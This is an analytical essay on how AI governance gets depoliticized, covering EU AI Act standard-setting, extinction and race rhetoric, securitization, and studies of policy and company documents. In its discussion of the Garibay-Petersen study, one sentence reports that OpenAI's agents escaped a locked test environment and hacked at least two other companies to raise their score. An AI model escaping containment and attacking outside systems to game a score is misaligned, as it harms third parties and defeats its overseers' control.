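The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These may be much smaller than the models that cross the compute threshold. The Act sets general requirements for things like data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The EU has made product law this way since 1985.

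The European Commission explained the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations, to write a standard. Commission officials check the result and, if they are satisfied, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A company may choose another method, but it must prove that the method is good enough.

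The theory fits standard-setting well. Legislators have handed a decision to an outside body that turns it into a rule, which combines institutional and rule-based depoliticization. The Commission said that standard-setting was "a private, independently operating activity" and that it had no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard met the legal requirements.

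Some of that content is political. A standard on accuracy might have to settle whether a good average score is enough if a hiring system does worse with older applicants. The definition of risk can be political too. For example, the Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as a way to meet the AI Act's rules on quality management, because the standard and the Act treat risk in fundamentally different ways. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may be the company's own, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives very well and still leave its customers at risk of harm.

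It is hard to find out who writes the standards. The work takes place in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee. The Commission answered that it held no official statistics. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

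The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This evidence against the complaint is not very strong, because an independent consultant may have industry clients and the Commission did not say how many experts had answered. Organizations representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups also take part, with EU funding, and a small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management. Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote or draft. The Commission considers a large role for industry reasonable, since companies have much of the expertise and will be the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to consult companies about how to run a test, but a weaker reason to let them help decide what score an applicant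 should have to accept.

### Late standards and a skipped vote

The Commission asked in May 2023 for the AI standards to be ready by April 2025. A timetable from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline then moved to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to take effect. In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay partly to the need for consensus in a large and diverse committee, and partly to requests for standards in areas that had no established practice. If he is right, broader participation contributed to the delay.

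CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. Normally a draft goes out for public comment and then to a formal vote. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft could now skip the vote if the first stage produced a positive result, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. People could still object to a draft, but it might acquire legal force before anyone had acted on their objections.

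The Commission also proposed changing the date on which the high-risk rules would apply. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act High-Risk Rules Timeline Fractures* reports that the original proposal would have let the Commission adjust the date based on when standards and guidance were ready. A delay in a private committee could then have postponed the legal protection of job applicants. But changing the date required amending the Act, so the question returned to Parliament and the Council, and the amendment was made in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Rule-based depoliticization was weaker here than it looked, because politicians had to reopen the law when the technical rules were not finished on time.

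Standards have since begun to take effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality management standard, EN 18286, in July 2026, and it gained legal effect in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. On 25 November the Ombudsman closed the inquiry without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). This clears the Commission of mishandling the process but leaves open whether private committees should be making these choices.

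The reply about published rules is weaker for standards than for compute thresholds. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonized standards because they form part of EU law, and the Commission accepts that it must disclose them once it has cited them. It does not accept that it must disclose drafts or meeting minutes, which could show people which options the committee rejected. Meanwhile, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as a paid download.

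Parliament and the member states can still formally object to a standard that does not meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its approval. Everyone else can comment during the public enquiry if they know a draft exists and can understand it.

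## Does talk of extinction and an unavoidable race close off choice or open it?

Talk of an unavoidable race closes off choice when people come to believe that no government could stop the race. Talk of extinction more often comes with a demand for choice. Many people who fear extinction have asked governments to slow or prohibit the most advanced AI, though they have said much less about who should make that decision.

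Arguments about whether talk of extinction and an unavoidable race closes off choice often combine three claims. Some people in AI say that progress, or a race with China, is inevitable. Persuading the public of this would be preference-shaping depoliticization, and also discursive depoliticization if people came to see AI as fate. Others say that the danger of extinction justifies exceptional measures, an argument that scholars of international relations call *securitization*. Critics say that attention to future risks displaces attention to present harms, and if people stopped discussing those harms, that would be societal depoliticization. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person can accept one and reject another. Someone who fears extinction, for example, may think governments can stop the race.

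### Is AI coming whatever anyone does?

In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) closely read 31 English-language texts by prominent commentators on technology to find shared assumptions. Most of the texts date from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They chose 13 texts by enthusiasts for AI, 10 by "catastrophists", 5 by critics of both groups and 3 that presented several views.

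Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found four themes. Writers compared human and artificial intelligence and treated AI as a matter for "humanity", although some workers and countries stand to lose much more than others. They described AI as acting by itself and escaping control, which left people only able to react. Enthusiasts treated market competition as the natural way to develop AI, while catastrophists wanted regulation that focused on existential threats more than on jobs. Both groups said that AI was advancing rapidly toward a single future and that people had to act at once. The researchers conclude that such talk politicizes AI by bringing decisions about it to everyone's attention, but also depoliticizes it by making only technology companies and sympathetic policymakers seem qualified to decide.

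This study by Garibay-Petersen and his co-writers is one of the few that apply the idea of depoliticization directly to AI. Its thirty-one hand-picked texts show that influential people wrote this way, but not how common their assumptions were or whether readers accepted them. The technical half of the argument has aged badly, because the researchers thought AI models were far from being able to act as agents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the political half does not depend on AI being weak or slow, since people can decide to stop something that is advancing quickly.

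The study's account of the catastrophists is less convincing. It includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "If we go ahead on this everyone will die" as an example of urgency, but the warning is conditional, and Yudkowsky was demanding that the world shut the work down. The study also quotes the phrases "out-of-control race" and "flourishing future" from a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but omits the signatories' view that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The signatories would have had no reason to sign the letter if they thought the future was fixed.

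Critics could make a better case with an older argument about climate change. The geographer Erik Swyngedouw, in *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change*, argues that warnings of catastrophe made the climate a political issue but removed conflict from the debate. Campaigners and governments presented climate change as a threat to the survival of all humankind and reduced it to one substance, carbon dioxide, that officials could measure, price and trade. People could then disagree about technologies, management and timing, but not about the capitalist economy that produced the emissions. Campaigners and governments called for radical change, in Swyngedouw's words, "so that nothing really has to change". On this account, talk of catastrophe can depoliticize an issue even when it comes with calls for drastic action.

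Swyngedouw was not writing about AI, so applying his argument to AI is an inference. Much of the argument fits. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a threat to everyone in general, and lawmakers use training compute as a measurable stand-in for danger, much as climate officials use carbon dioxide. Safety specialists then argue about tests and thresholds while the same companies keep owning the models. The argument fits calls for a ban much less well, because a ban would prohibit what many leading AI companies say they are trying to build. Swyngedouw could answer that the companies would still have the same owners. That is true, but hardly any regulation would count as political if only a change in the economic system did.

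People most often present AI as inevitable when they talk about competition. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes how each company justifies its speed by pointing to rivals, including Chinese ones, who might be less careful, until "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object that such reasoning turns a forecast that AI will match human abilities into an assumption that limits every other policy. They argue that the arrival of such AI should instead be one of the outcomes that policy can promote or prevent. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, adds that rising tension with China may increase the risk of catastrophe as much as reduce it, a trade-off that people overlook when they treat winning the race as a safety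 measure.

Part of the argument about competition is true, though. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the danger remains. If all the companies slow down together, none falls behind. Each company may therefore be right that it cannot stop on its own, even though all of them could stop under an enforceable agreement. Depoliticization occurs when a government concludes from a chief executive's real lack of options that it has none either. According to Hay, Labour ministers talked about world financial markets in much the same way.

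### Extinction as an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which places public issues on a scale. A *non-politicized* issue is one that the state does not deal with and the public does not debate. A *politicized* issue is part of public policy and requires government decisions and funding. An issue becomes *securitized* when somebody presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state or a people, and so justifies emergency measures outside the normal rules of politics.

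Buzan and his colleagues call presenting an issue this way a securitizing move, an attempt that succeeds if the relevant audience accepts it. They generally preferred to deal with issues through ordinary politics. Their scale also shows a danger that Hay's ladder leaves out. The issues at the top of the ladder are those the state openly deliberates about, but an issue can become so urgent that leaders stop deliberating.

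Garibay-Petersen and colleagues cite two writers on emergencies to explain how this happens. Elaine Scarry observes that people in an emergency assume they can either think or act, and since they must act, they stop thinking. Jonathan White argues that emergencies concentrate power in whoever seems best able to respond. Swyngedouw gives an extreme example from the environmentalist James Lovelock, who wrote that survival might require suspending democratic government, "as in war".

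Some reasoning about extinction could justify measures just as drastic. Loi and his co-writers object to calculations that count everyone who might ever live. With a trillion future people, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. A government that reasoned this way could set aside almost any present right or need. But the risk is serious even if we count only the 8 billion or so people now alive. A 1% chance of killing them all means about 80 million expected deaths, which is a reason for strong measures but not for ignoring everything else.

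So far, fear of extinction has not led governments to suspend normal politics. The closest American case is the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which officials issued without consulting the public. But they used an existing law and justified the order by the danger of hacking, a familiar national security concern. Fear of extinction could still lead to emergency powers, so a critic would be right to ask in advance who would hold them and when they would end.

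### Do future risks crowd out present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* discusses the 2023 advice from the editors of *Nature* to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the assumption that such talk draws attention away from present risks. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

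Participants in the three treatment groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups. Across the three studies, participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

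The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted p-value measures how easily chance could produce a change that large, allowing for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

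| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
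| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The second study was the only one in which people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, so the public has hardly accepted extinction as the most important threat.

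These results are good evidence against distraction in individual readers, but they cannot rule it out in newspapers or parliaments. Participants can give every danger a high score, while newspapers have limited front-page space and committees have limited time for hearings. Participants also read only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

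The evidence about institutions is much weaker. Loi and colleagues note that the charity Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. O'Sullivan points out that Biden's 2023 executive order discussed civil rights and labor but imposed its strongest duties only on the developers of the largest models. Neither example shows that the money or effort would otherwise have gone to present harms. Fear of extinction also does not explain why the British institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025, since its new priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms.

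*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype then distracts people from harms that AI causes today. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have made people worry more about existential risk, and higher investment need not stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

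In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) studied public controversy instead of individual opinion. Between 2021 and 2023, they asked experts on AI and society in Britain, France, Germany and Canada to identify the most important but possibly overlooked AI controversies of 2012 to 2022. Controversies they call "deep" arose when people used image recognition or recommendation algorithms in particular workplaces and everyday settings, and stayed closely connected to specific topics. "Wide" controversies about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, touched many topics but connected only thinly to each.

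The experts' answers suggested that debate had shifted from deep controversies to wide ones. Poletti and colleagues think the shift makes democratic accountability harder, because deep controversies tend to involve organized communities with a demonstrable stake, while wide ones involve the general public. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues similarly worry that the word "humanity" makes it harder for particular groups to organize.

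The consultation shows what experts considered important, but not how much journalists or legislators discussed it. The shift it records is toward generative AI, not extinction, so the arrival of a hugely popular product could explain the change. Still, the consultation suggests a harm that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not detect. People may worry about biased software as much as ever while campaigners against a particular system find it harder to be heard.

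Talk of extinction may not be persuasive enough to crowd out many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centered on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. They found that public concern rises when messages focus on more immediate harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health.

### Who would decide?

The best evidence against the charge of fatalism is what people worried about extinction have publicly asked for. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May a one-sentence statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The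 Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and has more than 71,000 signatures. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

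| Appeal | Who would decide | Acceptable courses |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | The laboratories, or governments if they did not pause quickly | Pause, then resume under audited safety rules, while using existing systems |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Not specified | Anything that reduces the risk |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Not specified for imposing the ban; scientists and the public would both have to support lifting it | Keep the ban, or lift it once both conditions are met |
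| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government would support work on the tools; not specified who would use them | Continue at the present pace, or slow down together |

The pause letter explicitly denies inevitability. Its signatories pointed out that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning. They also asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", which is a question about AI's purpose as well as its safety. They said unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, but they turned first to those leaders to carry out the pause. Laboratories and independent experts would then write the safety rules. Governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act, and would set up new regulators. The signatories did not explain how the public would take part.

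The extinction statement fits the charge of depoliticization better than the other three. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without promising to do anything differently. It is also a securitizing move, since it puts AI beside nuclear war, although governments can still pursue a "global priority" through ordinary budgets and laws. Its organizers did not present extinction as inevitable, and they wrote in the preamble that they hoped the statement would "open up discussion", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In the press release, the center also called it crucial to address the harms AI was already causing.

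The superintelligence statement gives the public the most power. Its signatories want the ban to last until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The public could therefore refuse a system that scientists agreed was safe because people did not want machines to replace them. But the signatories did not specify a vote, a legislature or any other way to measure public support.

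*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety, while 5% supported the existing state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took the second figure to mean that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because people who reject unregulated development or have no opinion may disagree about everything else. Even some signatories played down the public's role. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves out its second condition, public support.

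Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". In an early count, the signatories were about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the letter does not establish what most employees think. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories accepted that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, but they proposed to change that rather than treat it as unavoidable. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an arrangement could begin with just the United States and China, and his colleague Micah Carroll wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

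Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears extinction more than most of the letter's signatories, thought they had conceded too much. He objected that they began their case for more time with "To realize AI's potential", which presupposes that AI is a good thing that needs some extra care. He wrote that a bridge would close immediately if experts disagreed this badly about its safety. His complaint is close to Swyngedouw's, since the signatories invite debate about how fast to build AI but assume that somebody will build it. Mowshowitz defends the cautious wording because it let people with very different views sign.

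The letter does not settle who would decide when to slow down, and its supporters include the companies that the new tools would restrain. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI employee who signed, wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes instead of by individual companies. He wanted companies to begin by disclosing more about how they train their most advanced models and use them internally, because the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without that information.

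## What have studies of AI policy documents found?

Researchers who study AI policy documents have found that, since 2023, international bodies have written much more about risk and safety than about what AI is for, and have given the public little to do. This supports part of the charge of depoliticization. But most of the researchers were asking other questions, and they chose such different documents that their results are hard to combine.

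### How to code a frame

Many of these studies look for frames. As Entman explained in *Framing* (1993), a person who frames an issue selects some aspects of it and makes them more noticeable. This may define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, American journalists during the Cold War picked out foreign civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and favored American support for the other side. A writer can do several of these four things in one sentence, and may not do all of them in a text.

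What frames leave out can matter as much as what they include. Entman gives the example of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when leading Americans argued about whether to attack Iraq soon or to try sanctions first and probably attack later. They tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and journalists did not treat the idea as news. Critics of AI safety describe something similar when they complain that experts debate how to test powerful systems but not whether to build them.

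A frame study starts with a corpus, the set of texts to analyze. Researchers may collect every document of a certain kind, draw a random sample, or pick the documents they consider most important. They then write a codebook, a list of categories with rules for applying them, and use it to label the texts.

Take a line from a national AI strategy, the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025. According to Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, the administration called for the removal of any policy that unnecessarily hinders AI development or deployment. A coder might record it like this:

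| Function | Code | Evidence in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI is advancing more slowly than it could | "hinders" |
| Cause | Government policies | "any policy" |
| Moral judgment | Some of these policies are wasteful | "unnecessarily" |
| Remedy | Get rid of them | "removal" |

The moral judgment is the hardest to code. One coder might read "unnecessarily" as a criticism of government, while another might think it only limits which policies should be removed. It would be even harder to decide whether the line is depoliticizing, because the answer depends on which form of depoliticization the codebook describes. The administration did not present AI as fate, since it believed that rules could slow AI down. But it wanted to move decisions from government to companies, which is a step down Hay's ladder, and it assumed that faster development was desirable.

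Because coders disagree, careful researchers have two people code the same texts separately. They often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each read 100 sentences and mark those that give the public a say in a decision. Each marks 10 sentences, but they choose only 5 of the same ones. They also agree on 85 sentences that neither marked, so their observed agreement is 90%. If they had marked sentences at random at the same rate, they would have agreed 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9):

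κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0.44 is mediocre, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Sentences that give the public a say matter most for depoliticization but may be rare, so coders can disagree about them while agreeing about nearly everything else.

### From an active public to a passive one

*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2021) provides an earlier baseline. It examines 49 AI policy documents, all from before ChatGPT, to see how their writers hoped to resolve public controversy about the technology. The writers thought developers paid too little attention to society's needs and concerns, partly because a small number of large companies dominated AI. As a remedy, they proposed a more active society and a more active state that would promote AI, guard against its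 risks and help people take part in decisions. They also had high hopes that consulting many different publics would make AI more representative and equal.

These promises are politicizing but not very specific. Ulnicane and her colleagues point out that the writers did not explain how to stop vested interests from capturing the process, or what to do when the people they consulted could not agree.

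Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, then studied the first international initiatives on generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the UK's AI Safety Summit. In these initiatives, governance mostly meant managing risk, with debate over whether existential or immediate risks should come first. The purpose and direction of the technology received much less attention, and society was mainly expected to adapt and help reduce the risks. Ulnicane calls it a paradox that so many people use generative AI while so few have any part in governing it.

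She calls this approach a "governance fix". The term comes from the older idea of a technological fix, in which engineers offer a quick, cheap technical solution to a complicated social problem and see no need for public participation. In a governance fix, experts quickly design and carry out the rules without public deliberation about what the technology is for. Ulnicane's own summary, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, adds that technological fixes let companies promote their interests and spare policymakers the search for more complex answers. This is similar to Burnham's account of why governments depoliticize, although Ulnicane draws on a different literature.

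That literature is Responsible Innovation, an approach to technology policy that favors collective stewardship, two-way consultation with the public, and discussion of a technology's purpose as well as its risks. Ulnicane judges the initiatives by these three principles. The principles are reasonable, but a government that wrote a good policy on a narrow danger would rate poorly against them. For example, an agency can usually keep contaminated food out of shops without consulting the public about the purpose of food.

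Much of the difference between the findings of Ulnicane's two studies could come from the documents they examined. The first study covered AI policy in general, while the second covered a few initiatives that governments and international bodies had produced quickly in response to a new product. One of these was a summit about safety, so its organizers were bound to discuss risk. To show that governments promised the public an active role before ChatGPT and withdrew it afterward, a researcher would need to compare similar documents from the same governments over time.

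### How Britain changed the subject

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) examines how British policymakers responded to the alarm about existential threats that followed the release of ChatGPT and similar models. Cheung's method emphasizes the role of ideas in policy. She found that the government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to the interests of humanity as a whole. She also suggests that the ability to put digital issues on the policy agenda is becoming a distinct kind of power.

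In securitization theory's terms, the securitizing move succeeded with the British government, but ministers responded by setting up a testing institute rather than taking emergency measures. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues similarly argue that officials behind the international initiatives of 2023 described humanity as standing at a historic crossroads, then produced voluntary commitments, nonbinding codes and light-touch institutes. They are making an argument rather than reporting a coded study. They think officials focused on testing models before release and neglected the question of who sets the agenda for the most advanced AI.

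The effect of the crisis frame is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT. A government that suddenly saw what AI could do might have changed its policy even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The frame also did not constrain ministers for long, since Labour changed the institute's name and priorities in 2025.

In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), Cheung noted that governments claim to regulate AI in the public interest without making clear who the public is or what its interests are. Such vague terms can make particular uses of a technology look legitimate. A screenwriter who might lose work to AI and a patient hoping for a new drug both belong to the public, but they may want different policies.

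A document also won't usually show who was missing when officials wrote it. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey (2024) address this problem by drawing on their own experience as experts whom governments consulted in Britain and Canada. They treat policymaking as theater, with changing scenes and a limited number of roles, and deliberately don't analyze framing. Academics, for example, can appear as consultants for hire or as "good academics". They suspect that governments hold some consultations mainly to be seen listening.

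Powell and McKelvey describe a series of shifts in how AI was discussed in Britain. In the mid-2010s discussion focused on ethics, and companies issued principles and set up ethics boards. Attention then moved to technical questions, such as how to audit a model, and by 2023 to risk and safety. The government held the 2023 summit by invitation only, with many industry representatives, a few senior politicians and selected academics. It invited very few of Britain's many civil society groups. A research consultancy organized a parallel program, the AI Fringe, which covered subjects such as work, access and public accountability. Powell and McKelvey credit the AI Fringe with contributing to a bill on AI and employment rights drawn up for the Trades Union Congress.

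Powell and McKelvey's account draws on experience, since one of them had worked on JUST AI, a project that supported artists and researchers interested in racial justice, the environment and disability. Its slow, collaborative work often seemed out of step with what policymakers wanted at the time. This experience gives the account some of its value, because a researcher who read only the final documents would never learn that the project existed, but it also makes the account partial. Powell and McKelvey mention that they were not invited to the summit, and people whose subjects had come into fashion might remember the same years as a time when government finally started listening.

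### What a word count can miss

*Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations* (Qiu and Cheng, 2026) uses a much larger body of text and a more systematic method. Qiu and Cheng started with a catalog of AI governance initiatives by the organization Global Partners Digital. They selected formal documents that connected particular actors to established norms, then added important regulations issued up to 2024. The 47 documents were mostly declarations, recommendations and industry standards, along with two conventions and some national laws. Qiu and Cheng left out the EU's AI Act because its length would have made comparisons difficult.

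Qiu and Cheng used software to find words that appear much more often in 47 AI policy documents than in a large collection of ordinary American English, then read the most important ones in context. Safety ranked first among the principles. Nine related words, including "safe", "secure", "protect" and "prevent", appeared 2,410 times. The word "security" occurred in 38 of the documents and "safety" in 36. Earlier reviews of AI principles had given more prominence to values such as transparency, so Qiu and Cheng see a new global consensus on safety.

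The size of that consensus depends on what counts as safety. The words that most often accompany "protection" in these documents are "data", "privacy", "personal" and "consumer". Qiu and Cheng therefore count a good deal of writing about privacy under safety, even though they list privacy as a separate principle. Counting data protection under privacy instead would lower the total for safety and perhaps change the ranking.

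Qiu and Cheng also argue that the documents' authors securitize AI. The word most strongly associated with "security" is "national", whereas "safety" is associated with "function" and appears most often in technical standards. This is good evidence that many authors connect AI with national security, but weaker evidence that they securitize it in the sense used by Buzan and his colleagues, because an official can mention national security while proposing an ordinary budget.

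Qiu and Cheng's most original evidence is that the documents use the nouns "protection" and "prevention" far more often than the verbs "protect" and "prevent". With a noun, a writer can leave out who is supposed to act. A government that writes "the protection of personal data is essential", for example, hasn't named anyone responsible, as it would by writing "companies must protect personal data". Qiu and Cheng think this use of nouns makes protection look like a settled fact instead of something people still have to fight for.

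This would be a subtle form of depoliticization, but "data protection" is also the name of a branch of law. Lawyers tend to use abstract nouns whatever the subject, so a fair test would compare these documents with regulations on subjects that no one describes as depoliticized.

The second most prominent principle was "human-centric" AI. The word "human" appeared 1,686 times, and 33 documents referred to international human rights law. This is compatible with Ulnicane's finding that the public has a passive role, because much of the discussion is about human oversight, in which a person checks or corrects an AI system's decision. For example, a bank employee may review an automated loan refusal, but customers still have no say in whether the bank should use the system. Human rights give people more than oversight does, since they provide grounds for a complaint or a lawsuit, but they don't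 give people a vote on what AI should be for.

Studies of declarations and standards have another limit, because drafters usually remove whatever the parties cannot agree on and the finished text shows more consensus than the meeting did. Documents from an earlier stage show more of the disagreement. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite Onur Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act, which found competing views of what AI is, whether law can steer it and how far lawmakers should intervene. Qiu and Cheng cite the political scientist Regine Paul, who concluded from interviews and legislative documents that the Act's risk categories were a "political decision and value statement". This is stronger evidence of a political choice behind technical language than a word count.

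### What companies mean by safety

Companies write about safety too, and they control most of the decisions. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a paper for the computing conference CHI, analyzes 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results. About half were updates on things like policy changes and new committees, and most of the others were opinion pieces. Two of them separately coded five documents from each company, revised the codebook and repeated the process. One then coded the full set.

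Studies have found that AI companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but rarely make clear who will answer for harm that has already happened. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty normally lets the person it protects sue, which humanity cannot easily do. The companies also describe safety as a process of testing and improvement that continues after release. This is realistic because nobody can foresee everything users will do, but it also makes the public part of the testing.

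De and colleagues conclude that the companies present themselves as indispensable guardians of AI while limiting outside control. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". But Anthropic also urged governments to act promptly, and the companies supported some enforceable rules on transparency. The companies therefore seem to be trying to influence which political decisions governments make, rather than to keep AI out of politics entirely.

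De and colleagues used "responsibility" as a search term, so it is unsurprising that they found the companies writing about it often. The contrast with accountability is more informative because they searched for that word too. They studied only what the companies published, so their results do not show whether readers believed it or whether officials copied it into policy.

### Is the future fixed in these texts?

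Discursive depoliticization appears in some government documents. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, though they had different plans for it. Governments that invest in a technology because they see it as inevitable then need it to succeed, which gives them a further reason to keep investing.

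Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants faster technological progress and considers regulation an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on present harm to marginalized communities and defends the right to refuse harmful technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined how each text describes the future, society, the role of science, and how much control people have.

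Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the solution it proposes. This is a very loose use of "deterministic". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning, like Yudkowsky's, is conditional, since the institute wants an international "off switch" for AI development. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they say that this still leaves only two options, to halt development or to face disaster.

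One text per group can illustrate an outlook but can't show how many people hold it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find deterministic assumptions in government policy, such as the compute threshold in Biden's executive order, but say they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers. They suggest that future researchers interview the people involved.

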